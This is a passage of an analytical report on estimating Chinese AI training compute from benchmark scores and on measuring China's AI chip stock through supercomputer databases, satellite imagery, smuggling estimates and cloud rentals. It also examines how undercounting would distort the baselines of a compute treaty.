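where S is the percentage score, C the training compute, g the score from guessing, m the midpoint of the curve and k its steepness. Solving for compute gives

log₁₀ C = m + (1/k) × ln((S − g) / (100 − S))

In a hypothetical multiple-choice test with four answers per question, g is 25. If the reference models give a midpoint of 10²⁴ FLOP (m = 24) and a steepness of 2, a score of 90 per cent implies 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the scores of models with the same compute commonly differ by five points either way, the true figure could be anywhere from 4.9 × 10²⁴ to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

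The method is least reliable near the top of the scale. On this curve, raising a score from 60 to 62 per cent increases the compute estimate by 13 per cent, but raising it from 95 to 97 per cent nearly doubles the estimate. A few badly worded questions could shift a score by two points. The leading models, which matter most to a count of large training runs, are also the most likely to score near the maximum.

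Compute estimates for new leading models are often extrapolations, because these models score above the range of the reference models. The American companies with the highest-scoring models do not publish their training compute, so the upper end of the curve relating test scores to compute has to come from older or smaller models. Combining several tests won't help if all of them lack high-scoring reference models.

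### Epoch AI's 11 imputed models

Epoch AI's database had no compute figures for some important models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Epoch imputed 11 of the missing figures from benchmark scores for its January 2025 comparison of Chinese and other models. It used these figures in the analysis but kept them out of the main dataset because they were "more speculative than most other estimates". Including them made no noticeable difference to the main result.

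Keeping them separate was sensible because a few bad estimates may not distort a growth trend based on dozens of models much, but someone who downloads the dataset may look up a single model and treat its figure as a measurement. The analysis gave no error range for the 11. Under Epoch AI's current labels, a "speculative" estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP would have a 90 per cent interval from about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶, which is too wide to show whether a model is above or below the EU threshold.

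The practice may since have changed. Epoch AI's documentation lists benchmark imputation as one of its methods for estimating compute, and Stanford HAI's 2026 chart, which draws on the database, includes a figure for Doubao-pro. That figure may not come from benchmark scores, because a company's statements about model size or hardware can also support a rough guess. Readers should check the notes on an entry like this for the method used before comparing its figure with V4-Pro's.

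Related models also provide a rough check. ByteDance's Seed1.5-Thinking has 20 billion active parameters. If Doubao-pro had the same number, it would have needed about 83 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice what Alibaba reported for Qwen3. A figure above 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore imply that Doubao-pro was much larger or that ByteDance trained it on an unusually large amount of text.

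Zhipu, now called Z.ai, later published enough about GLM-4.5 for its training compute to be estimated at 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the estimate from test scores is several times higher for the older GLM-4-Plus, the curve relating scores to compute might be wrong, or Zhipu might have become much more efficient by the time it trained GLM-4.5. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is a good reason to recheck the GLM-4-Plus estimate.

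Spending can at least set an upper limit on estimates of a training run's compute. Z.ai disclosed its compute spending on research and development when it went public, and no single run paid for from that budget could have cost more than the total. But Epoch AI found that final runs took only a minority of such spending, so this limit would catch only a large overestimate.

### How well do scores track compute?

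DeepSeek's own models provide a partial test. The company compared three base models (models before post-training) under the same conditions. V3.2 has the same number of active parameters as V3 and builds on its training, so its compute was at least V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | At least 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
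| MMLU, questions on academic subjects | 87.8 | 88.7 | 90.1 |
| SimpleQA-Verified, short factual questions | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| BigCodeBench, programming tasks | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |

V4-Flash beat V3.2 on MMLU with at least a quarter less compute. V4-Pro used nearly four times as much compute as V4-Flash but scored only 1.4 points higher on the same test. V3.2 came first on BigCodeBench, so a curve based on that test alone would put its compute above V4-Pro's. Only the factual questions clearly separated the largest run from the other two, perhaps because a larger model can store more facts. Three models from one company are a small sample, but the differences between tests are large enough to cast doubt on any estimate based on a single test.

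Estimates based on benchmark scores are also complicated by the fact that many models can reason for a short or a long time before they answer. On a set of competition mathematics problems from February 2026, V4-Pro solved 31.7 per cent with reasoning turned off and 95.2 per cent with it at the maximum. V4-Flash went from 40.8 to 94.8 per cent. This reasoning happens after training, so it adds nothing to training compute. Comparing V4-Flash at maximum effort with reference models that answered immediately would make the estimate much too high. The reverse comparison would make it too low.

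### Distillation and efficiency

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student can learn from good answers and worked solutions without repeating all the training the teacher needed to produce them. The student's scores then partly reflect the teacher's compute, so benchmark imputation overstates the compute used to train the student.

Counting operations has the opposite problem. It gives too low a figure if the aim is to measure all the compute that went into the student. Suppose a Chinese developer trains a student with 30 billion active parameters on one trillion tokens written by a teacher with 300 billion. Training the student takes 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Generating the text takes about two operations per active parameter per token, or 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is more than three times as much, and the usual formula leaves it out. If the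 teacher belongs to an American company and the developer used it over the internet, the text was generated on the American company's chips, and neither country's training total would include that compute.

Distillation became a political dispute in 2026. Reuters reported, in a story on the V4 launch carried by The Standard, that the White House had accused China the day before of stealing American AI labs' intellectual property on an industrial scale. Anthropic and OpenAI had also accused DeepSeek of improperly distilling their models. China's embassy in Washington called the allegations baseless. DeepSeek has said that V3's data came from web pages and that it did not intentionally use synthetic data generated by OpenAI.

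DeepSeek's reply is narrower than the accusation. It concerns V3, not V4, and doesn't mention Anthropic. It also leaves open whether text from OpenAI's models got into the training data by accident, which could easily have happened because people had posted so much of it online. But the accusations, as The Standard reports them, don't include an estimate of how much distilled text DeepSeek used, so they can't be used to correct a compute estimate.

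Greater efficiency could explain much of the same result. Epoch AI argues that companies short of compute can compete by using it better, and that this is how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. The shortage is real, since Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. V4-Flash also beat V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's tests, which fits the argument, but DeepSeek changed both the design and the data, and better data might include text from other models.

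Under either explanation, imputation overestimates compute, so who is right matters less for a compute database. Training a model specifically for well-known tests also leads to overestimates.

Estimating training compute from benchmark results is risky, as Kimi K3 shows. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. An estimate based on those results would put K3's training compute in the same range as that of the American models. But Moonshot could have got the same results with a tenth as much compute and better methods, or by choosing benchmarks that suited its model.

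The estimate can also be too low. A developer may spend much of a training run on abilities that the chosen tests barely measure, such as understanding video or writing in Chinese, or may waste compute on poor data or a bad design. If the reference models are unusually efficient, any less efficient model will appear to have used less compute than it did. This could become common, because the recent large models with known compute include many efficient Chinese ones. A curve based on DeepSeek and Qwen models might give a fair estimate for Doubao-pro but understate the training compute used by an American company that had no shortage of chips.

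## How much of China's AI hardware do the databases capture?

When a company discloses neither its training tokens nor its chips, the hardware it could have used gives a rough limit on its training compute. The best-tested count of that hardware comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study by Konstantin Pilz of Georgetown University and three colleagues, which underlies Epoch AI's clusters database. They estimated that they had recorded 10 to 20 per cent of China's AI computing performance, about the same share as for the world as a whole, but they had found almost none of the chips that ByteDance and Tencent reportedly own.

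### How the researchers found Chinese machines

Pilz and colleagues counted a system as an AI supercomputer if it used AI chips, stood on a single campus and, when it began operating, had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. By March 2025 that threshold was about 2,000 H100-equivalents. A company that spread its chips over many small sites could therefore own a lot of computing power and have no entry.

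Most of the search was automated. A program searched Google for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" for every 12-day period from January 2019 to March 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o then processed more than 20,000 websites and extracted the name and chip count of each machine mentioned. This produced about 2,500 candidates, which the researchers checked by hand. They added machines from the Top500, Epoch AI's models database and several smaller lists. The dataset grew to 825 entries, but they used only 470 to compare countries, after removing those that were too small, doubtful, duplicated or still planned.

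The published search terms are in English, and the only chips they name are Nvidia's V100, A100 and H100. They omit the H800, the H20 and Huawei's chips. For China, the researchers relied more on two Chinese-language analysts, who searched for systems in mainland China and Hong Kong, and on existing lists of Chinese machines. An Epoch AI employee later rechecked most of the Chinese entries.

Pilz and colleagues often found an announcement but couldn't turn it into a usable figure. Chinese owners tended to leave out the type or number of chips, or to state a machine's speed without the number format, which can change the figure by a factor of two. Some gave one total for several campuses or reported only the number of server racks. The same problems occurred in other countries, but less often.

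### The withheld search method

Pilz and colleagues do not explain how the two analysts searched, and they leave out details that would identify the Chinese machines. They write that after earlier public reports cited Chinese websites, some of those pages were redacted or replaced with malware, and they wanted to keep this from happening to their own sources.

Withholding the sources was sensible, because publishing them might have made the next update of the database worse. As a result, outsiders can repeat the search for American machines but not for Chinese ones. They also can't tell whether the analysts searched as thoroughly for machines from 2021 as for those from 2024. If the search for 2021 machines was less thorough, some of the recorded growth in Chinese capacity may come from better searching.

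Pilz offers to share the method on request, so independent researchers could still review it. Chinese officials are best placed to correct the list, but the researchers also have the most reason to keep it from them.

### What the coverage tests found

Pilz and colleagues tested their dataset against outside estimates of national capacity, chip production and company holdings, and against a list of large training runs.

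| Test | China | United States or world |
|---|---|---|
| Total 16-bit performance, 2020 to 2024 | 10 to 20 per cent | No comparable total |
| Nvidia chips | Under 1.5 per cent of H800s and A800s, no H20s | 20 to 37 per cent of H100s and H200s |
| Chips that companies reportedly held or bought by the end of 2024 | ByteDance 3 per cent, Tencent none | Meta 43 per cent, Microsoft 14 to 25, Google 5, Amazon and Apple none |
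| Google's own AI chips | Not applicable | Under 4 per cent |
| A plausible machine for the 25 largest training runs | 16 of 25 | 12 of 25 worldwide |

Coverage of American companies is uneven too. Google uses its own chips mainly in its own data centres and has little reason to publicise them. The dataset includes some older Amazon systems but none of the 200,000 H100s that Amazon reportedly bought in 2024, and it includes nothing from Apple. So the dataset can miss nearly all of a large company's hardware even if the company isn't Chinese and doesn't fear sanctions.

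Even so, the dataset includes a much smaller share of chips for the Chinese companies as a group than for the American ones. According to the reports that Pilz and colleagues used, the six American companies in the test had between 1.55 and 1.93 million Nvidia chips, of which the dataset includes about 332,000, or 17 to 21 per cent. ByteDance and Tencent together had 540,000, of which it includes 8,000, or 1.5 per cent. The researchers warn that nobody can verify the reports and that some contradict each other, but errors in them are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

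The dataset is just as incomplete for H800s and for A800s, another Nvidia chip made for China. Chinese companies bought at least 200,000 of these chips, and the dataset includes about 2,000. DeepSeek trained V3 on a single cluster of roughly that size, so the dataset may not include any other large H800 system. The researchers also left out about 30,000 H20s that DeepSeek probably owned, because they were unsure whether the chips were all in one place.

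### Why does China's total look better than its companies' results?

The national test measures performance, while the company test counts chips. Suppose a Chinese city opens a computing centre and announces a speed of 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about as much as 5,000 H100s, without naming its chips. The researchers can add that speed to China's total, but they can't add the chips to the count for any type. Pilz and colleagues say such entries are especially common for China.

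Public bodies also publicise their machines more than companies do, and the researchers believe they covered government systems much better than private ones. China has many public or partly public AI supercomputers, so its recorded total could look reasonable even if its largest technology companies were almost absent from the data.

The numbers fit this explanation. The recorded Chinese machines had a combined speed of 1.46 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at the end of 2024, equivalent to about 148,000 H100s. ByteDance's 8,000 recorded chips and the 2,000 H800s and A800s could have supplied at most 7 per cent of that. The rest must have come from other owners, other chips or machines whose chips are unknown.

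Some of ByteDance's and Tencent's chips may also be outside China. These would count towards the companies' holdings but not China's national total, which would further lower the companies' apparent coverage.

The dataset supports a rough figure for all of China much better than a figure for any single developer. This is a serious weakness for studying the largest training runs, because private companies do most of them.

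### Machines behind the largest training runs

Pilz and colleagues looked for a machine that could have performed each of the 25 largest training runs in Epoch AI's notable models data as of March 2025, then did the same for the 25 largest Chinese runs. They found a plausible machine for about half of the overall list and two-thirds of the Chinese one, and concluded that coverage was slightly better for China.

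But the Chinese list includes much smaller runs. Four Chinese models were among the world's 25 largest, and the researchers found a plausible machine for only one of them, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They found one for 10 of the 18 American models in the top 25. The three Chinese models without a machine were Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus and GLM-4 and ByteDance's Doubao-pro. Estimates of training compute are also weak for GLM-4-Plus and Doubao-pro, so a hardware record would have been most useful for those two.

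Most of the 16 Chinese matches are also weak. In eight cases, the developer had a suitable machine, but nobody had confirmed that the run used it. Six of those eight are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. In four more, the machine is in the dataset only because the developer described it when reporting the run. The other four matches are based on separate evidence, and two of them are for DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

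### How reliable is the Chinese total?

The figure of 10 to 20 per cent depends on estimates of China's total 16-bit performance by IDC, a market research company.

| End of year | Recorded by Pilz and colleagues (FLOP/s) | IDC's total for China (FLOP/s) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.05 × 10¹⁹ | 7.50 × 10¹⁹ | 14 per cent |
| 2021 | 1.88 × 10¹⁹ | 1.55 × 10²⁰ | 12 per cent |
| 2022 | 3.46 × 10¹⁹ | 2.60 × 10²⁰ | 13 per cent |
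| 2023 | 4.18 × 10¹⁹ | 4.17 × 10²⁰ | 10 per cent |
| 2024 | 1.46 × 10²⁰ | 7.25 × 10²⁰ | 20 per cent |

Coverage roughly doubled during 2024, as the recorded total rose 3.5-fold while IDC's rose only 1.7-fold. Much of the recorded growth therefore came from better coverage. Pilz and colleagues nevertheless describe the coverage as consistent and conclude that growing Chinese secrecy has had little effect on it.

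IDC's total probably includes systems too small to count as AI supercomputers, which would make the true coverage somewhat higher. But IDC's researchers would have had difficulty finding smuggled chips, and any they missed would make the true coverage lower.

Chip deliveries provide a rough check on IDC's total for 2024. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about one million chips to China in 2024 and that Huawei made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips. If nearly all the Nvidia chips were H20s, they had a combined speed of about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and Huawei's had about 0.75 × 10²⁰. The 200,000 or more H800s and A800s from 2023 would add between 0.6 and 2 × 10²⁰, depending on the mix. Together, these chips would make up 40 to 58 per cent of IDC's total. Older chips, other Chinese designs and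 smuggled chips could plausibly account for the rest, so IDC's figure seems roughly right, though it could easily be off by a third.

Pilz and colleagues found no comparable total for the United States. They call American and Chinese coverage similar, but the Chinese percentage is based on a market researcher's national total, and the American one on estimates from chip production and company holdings. The percentages could be equal by coincidence, or because both are so rough.

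The Chinese figure also depends on the unit. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from a chip's speed with 8-bit numbers. Many older chips run no faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, so they count for about half as much as they would if the measure were 16-bit speed. The Chinese machines recorded by March 2025 had the 16-bit speed of about 190,000 H100s, but Pilz and colleagues put them at 110,000 H100-equivalents.

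### Counting chips from satellite images

In November 2026, Cottier and Bye used Epoch AI's satellite method to estimate the capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). The method can work even when an owner publishes nothing about its chips, because the chips need cooling and most of the cooling equipment is on the roof.

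The campus has three zones with almost identical three-storey buildings. In the North zone, one roof had three cooling towers and a few small chillers and another had no visible cooling equipment, so Cottier and Bye concluded that these buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. They counted four buildings with dense cooling, two in the South zone and two in the West. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they estimated that the computers in all four could use 286 megawatts.

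They then looked for signs that the buildings were working. One image showed what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, some of the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when a fan turns while the satellite takes the picture. Three of the buildings seemed to be running. The fourth showed no activity, and a public disclosure implied that in September it was complete but not yet in use. Epoch AI's data centers database lists the campus as *Huawei Horinger* and gives 170 megawatts for the part in operation.

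Cottier and Bye couldn't tell from power alone which chips were inside, so they assumed that Huawei had filled its own data centre with its own chips, about four months after selling or producing them. They used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales to work out that the three buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. Each 910C has about 0.76 times the speed of an H100. Together, the two types of chip amount to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

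Cottier and Bye checked the result against the number of chips Huawei could have installed. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have used about 11 per cent of them, which makes the estimate plausible. But this check would catch only a large error, since a true share of 6 or 20 per cent would have seemed plausible too. It is also not fully independent, because they used the same sales data to decide which chips to expect.

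The assumption about chips is safe enough at a Huawei site, but riskier at a data centre that rents space to many companies. Nvidia's B200 uses 1,000 watts, or about 2,000 including its share of the server and network, using the allowance in the Pilz study. The same 170 megawatts could therefore run about 84,000 B200s, equivalent to roughly 210,000 H100s. The building would have 2.6 times the computing capacity, but its roofs would look much the same.

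### How many Chinese sites are on the map?

Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, counted three Chinese sites among the more than 60 in Epoch AI's database in July 2026. By November the database had 99 sites, including at least three in China: Horinger, another Huawei site at Wuhu, and one in Ulanqab owned by the data centre company VNET. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data centre regions and judged that only Wuhu and Ulanqab were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

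Epoch AI publishes a coverage figure for the world but no known figure for China, so the estimate here is very rough. Liang reports that the sites on record in July had the capacity of about 12 million H100s, or 27 per cent of the world's AI compute, which puts the world total at about 44 million. If China had about a tenth of this, as Epoch AI's customs-based estimate suggests, it had the capacity of about 4.4 million H100s. Three sites of Horinger's size would hold about 250,000, or 6 per cent of that. China's share of world compute and the size of the other two sites are both uncertain, so the true coverage could be double or half this, but it would probably still be well below 27 per cent.

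The database may still record China's three largest sites correctly and miss hundreds of smaller ones, especially if China spreads its computing across smaller sites than the US does. Colossus 2, the largest American site, has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger, so adding a site that size raises coverage far more than adding a large Chinese one.

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) describes more than 1,000 Chinese data centres mapped in SemiAnalysis's commercial database, run by over 60 operators and with more than 24 gigawatts of capacity. The paper puts American capacity at 56 gigawatts. The SemiAnalysis count includes data centres of every kind, many of which may hold no AI chips, so comparing it with Epoch AI's three sites does not measure Epoch AI's coverage.

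Until September 2026, SemiAnalysis's model covered more than 5,000 sites worldwide but none in China. Everlyn and colleagues say that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. They explain that the biggest tenant doesn't file annual accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, several of the largest landlords have never been listed on a stock exchange, and most of the useful documents are in Chinese. Only paying customers can see their building-by-building data, so outsiders would find it hard to check this work too.

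### Smuggled chips

Satellite images may reveal a data centre full of smuggled chips, but it looks like any other from above. If researchers assume that it holds Chinese chips, or the weaker Nvidia chips that China can buy legally, they will underestimate its computing capacity. The owner has a reason not to correct them, since doing so would expose the smuggling.

Estimates of the number of smuggled chips vary widely. Blablová and Rahman write that tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia chips probably reached China illegally, while Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate by the researcher Erich Grunewald that over 100,000 may have been smuggled in 2024. Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China that year, far more than either estimate, but most of them were slow. A million H20s have about the same computing speed as 150,000 H100s, so 100,000 smuggled H100s would have added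 about two-thirds to that speed.

More recent claims are in dollars. *AI competition with China continues to heat up*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes a congressional hearing on the subject at which the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said the Justice Department had announced a $2.5 billion chip smuggling case the month before. That sum would buy about 83,000 H100s at $30,000 each. In December 2026, a commentary on ChinaTechNews.com, *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*, put the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion, which would buy about 330,000 H100s at the same price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that the company had broken no trade laws.

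These conversions are only illustrations. Smugglers charge more than the normal price, so the same money buys fewer chips, and they may have been selling newer chips that cost more but are much faster. A criminal case also covers only what investigators have found and may include chips that never reached China. No database should add $10 billion worth of chips to China's stock without knowing which chips they were.

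Some of Huawei's production is hidden as well. According to Blablová and Rahman, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is estimated to have made more than two million of the silicon dies used in the Ascend 910B for companies secretly acting for Huawei, after American export controls took effect. TSMC says it has complied with all regulations. A die still needs memory and packaging before it becomes a working chip, so the number of dies doesn't directly give the number of finished chips. But an estimate of Huawei's output based only on Chinese factories would miss chips made with these dies.

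Estimates of world supply usually include smuggled Nvidia chips, because Epoch AI estimates total sales from Nvidia's revenue, which includes the original sale of each chip. The chips are more likely to be listed under the wrong owner or country than to be missing. If a company in Southeast Asia buys 10,000 chips and secretly sends them to China, the world total will be right, but the chips will be counted in the buyer's country instead of China.

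### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese developers can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting time on machines in other countries. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* argues that researchers have a reasonably good idea of how much hardware China makes and buys, but not of how much it rents. When it was written, the United States did not limit how much computing a customer could rent through the cloud, even on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If cloud companies track their Chinese customers' use, they don't publish the figures or, as far as the author knows, give them to the American government.

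*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that an American agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rent Nvidia chips overseas, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice. According to the ChinaTechNews.com commentary, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access in November. ChinaTalk had argued that the US government needed checks like those banks make on their customers, because without them it could not know how Chinese companies were using American computing.

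Such checks could produce much better data than satellite images, which show at most that a data centre in Malaysia is running. Only the operator knows whose programs run on its chips, and even it may have only the name of a subsidiary or reseller. The government that ordered the checks would own the results, which might never reach a public database.

### Location, owner and user

China's computing capacity can therefore mean the chips in China, the chips that Chinese companies own, or the chips that Chinese companies use. The table uses four imaginary data centres to show how much the three totals can differ.

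| Data centre | H100-equivalents | Location | Owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company's own site at home | 100,000 | China | China | China |
| A Chinese company's own site abroad | 30,000 | Malaysia | China | China |
| An American cloud site, rented to a Chinese developer | 50,000 | Malaysia | United States | China |
| A Chinese cloud site, rented to a German carmaker | 10,000 | China | China | Germany |
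| **China's total** | | **110,000** | **140,000** | **180,000** |

None of these totals is wrong, but they measure different things. A count by location matters most to an inspector, who needs permission from the country where the data center stands. A count by owner shows who could sell or move the chips. A count by user comes closest to measuring what a country's developers could train, but it is the hardest to make and can change within days when a rental contract ends.

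Epoch AI's databases assign compute to countries in different ways. Pilz and colleagues compare countries by where the machines are located, and warn that location doesn't determine who owns or can use them. The chip owners database classifies chips by ownership. The models database lists a training run under the developer's country, wherever the chips were. If a Chinese company trained a model on the rented site in Malaysia, the run would count as Chinese and the hardware as Malaysian or American. An analyst who compared the two records might then conclude that the company had trained a model too large for its chips, or that it had smuggled chips.

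Mixing the three methods can also lead to counting the same chips twice. If the United States reported the chips its companies own and China reported the chips its companies use, both would include the 50,000 H100-equivalents that the American cloud company rents out. If both countries reported only the chips on their own territory, neither would include them.

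## How would undercounting bias a treaty baseline?

Two governments could agree to count chips by location, in the same unit and on the same date, and still start from totals that are too low, because no database records every chip. The ratio between the two countries' totals will also be wrong unless the database records the same share of each country's chips. Which country gains from that error depends on the treaty's rule and on how much hardware its inspectors can find.

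### The arithmetic of coverage

Coverage is the share of what exists that a database records:

recorded amount = coverage × true amount

Dividing the American version of this equation by the Chinese one and rearranging gives

true ratio = recorded ratio × (Chinese coverage ÷ American coverage)

In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in March 2025 and China had 15 per cent, a ratio of 5 to 1. The paper estimates that the dataset covers 10 to 20 per cent of the capacity in China and a similar share in the United States. If both shares fall within that range, the true ratio could be anywhere between 2.5 to 1 and 10 to 1.

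| American coverage | Chinese coverage | True ratio, United States to China |
|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent | 15 per cent | 5 to 1 |
| 20 per cent | 10 per cent | 2.5 to 1 |
| 10 per cent | 20 per cent | 10 to 1 |

People who quote the shares often leave this out. In December 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) told the US Commerce Secretary that America had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power. A campaign page by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, gives the 75 and 15 per cent figures as shares of the world's AI supercomputing capacity.

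Smuggled chips add to China's stock but not to America's, so omitting them undercounts only China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates. The first, about 530,000, starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say left the legal supply chain, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second, about 700,000, multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles. The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that comes to light, which the researchers put at between 10 and 80 per cent.

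According to the same report, the alleged cases equal about a quarter of the chips China imported legally or made itself, so that legal stock must be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If 72 per cent of them are in the United States, as Epoch AI's customs data suggest, the American stock is 14.4 million. The American lead is then 12 to 1 without the smuggled chips, 7.7 to 1 with the middle estimate of smuggling and 5.1 to 1 with the highest. If the highest estimate is right, a database that listed every American chip and every legal Chinese one, but no smuggled ones, would overstate the American lead by a factor of 2.3.

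### When better searching looks like faster building

A growth rate depends on coverage at two dates:

recorded growth = true growth × (later coverage ÷ earlier coverage)

Coverage of Chinese hardware doubled in 2024, so the recorded total rose 3.5-fold while IDC's estimate for the whole country rose only 1.7-fold.

Suppose a treaty let each country keep building at its past pace for two more years. China's stock could grow 12-fold based on the recorded figures, but only threefold based on IDC's. With the recorded figures, China's allowance would be four times too large because researchers had become better at finding its machines.

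A year earlier, in 2023, the database understated Chinese growth instead. Recorded performance rose 21 per cent while IDC's total rose 60 per cent, so coverage fell from 13 to 10 per cent. The Federal Reserve's figures from the same database show almost no Chinese growth in the first seven months of 2025. The choice of reference year could therefore make China appear to be building faster than any other country or to have stopped building. Averaging over a longer period reduces the error. From 2020 to 2024 the recorded total grew 93 per cent a year, compared with 76 per cent for IDC's.

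IDC's total may have missed smuggled chips. Epoch AI's smuggling report estimates that about 159,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2024. If IDC missed all of them, and few were smuggled in 2023, China's true growth in 2024 was about 2.1-fold and coverage rose to 17 per cent instead of 20. The recorded trend would still be much too steep.

Coverage of American chips also changes over time. Epoch AI warns that its data on chip owners are weaker before 2023, and the data include Google's own chips only from 2023. An analyst who compared 2022 with 2023 would mistake the addition of these chips to the data for new American construction.

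Counts of models tend to have the opposite problem in the latest year, because many entries are still missing. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, therefore fitted their forecast to data from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024. A treaty baseline that used the newest year would understate recent growth, probably more so for China, whose 2024 count seems to have risen more than America's since it was first published.

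### Four designs compared

If a database records 20 per cent of American hardware and 10 per cent of Chinese hardware, recorded stocks of 75 American and 15 Chinese units represent true stocks of 375 and 150. The table applies four treaty rules to these figures.

| Rule | If inspectors count only recorded hardware | If inspectors count all hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Cap at the recorded level | Nobody cuts anything; 300 American and 135 Chinese units escape the cap | The United States gives up 80 per cent of its stock, China 90 |
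| Cut of 20 per cent from the recorded level | The United States gives up 4 per cent of its stock, China 2 | The United States gives up 84 per cent, China 92 |
| Ratio fixed at the recorded 5 to 1 | The true ratio stays at 2.5 to 1 | China must halve its stock, unless the United States doubles its own |
| Registration above a set size | Owners register 20 per cent of American hardware and 10 per cent of Chinese | Owners register everything above the set size, whatever the database shows |

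Under the first three rules, China gains from the undercount if inspectors see only what the database shows, and loses if they see everything. In practice, inspectors would start with the known sites and find others over time. A Chinese government that had accepted a cap at the recorded level would therefore have a reason to resist every improvement in inspection.

### Caps and percentage cuts

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of security devices built into AI chips, suggests capping the data centre computing each state can deploy, to preserve the balance of power by stopping one state from getting too far ahead. According to the study, tracking the chip supply would be enough to enforce the cap, even without the devices. A census based on chip makers' records and government registries would provide the starting figures, and would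 probably find far more computing than a public database does.

A "cap" can also apply to single models. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft written with the AI policy campaigner Andrea Miotti, would ban developing AI systems above a compute threshold. That kind of cap does not require knowing a country's total stock.

If a treaty cuts recorded hardware by a percentage, the country with lower coverage gives up a smaller share of its true stock. A 20 per cent cut removes only 20 per cent multiplied by the fraction of the stock that is recorded. This makes a percentage cut less fair than it looks next to a cap, since both sides appear to give up the same share. The treaty can avoid the problem by applying the percentage to whatever inspectors find. In the example, the two countries would then keep 300 and 120 units, and the true ratio would still be 2.5 to 1.

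Older arms treaties mostly avoided percentages. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed the ships to scrap by name. The START treaty of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each, and each had to phase out more than 4,000. Negotiators could check a list of battleships line by line, which would be much harder with millions of chips.

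*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposed AI agreements. The measures include limits on chip production, but the paper has no category for cutting each country's existing stock by a percentage.

### Fixed ratios

The closest real proposal to a treaty that fixes a compute ratio is an export rule. In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP asked the Commerce Department to hold China's total computing power to 10 per cent of America's. Officials would estimate the Chinese total from a yearly intelligence assessment and approve or refuse chip sales accordingly.

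The ratio in this proposal is a political choice, not a figure derived from a recorded baseline, so undercounting China has the opposite effect from the one in the table. Suppose the American stock is 14.4 million H100-equivalents, which gives China an allowance of 1.44 million. If officials included only China's legal imports and domestic production, they would count 1.2 million and approve the sale of another 240,000. With 660,000 smuggled chips included, China would end up with 2.1 million, and the true ratio would be 6.9 to 1. The committee's letter could lead officials to make this mistake, because it defines China's total as domestic production plus "chips sold into China" and doesn't mention smuggled ones.

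The choice of database also affects whether chip sales to China could continue. On the clusters data that the committee cited in December, China has a fifth of America's computing power, twice the proposed limit of a tenth, so officials would have to stop all sales immediately. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) puts the current ratio of American to Chinese computing power between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. At the upper end of that range, some sales could go ahead.

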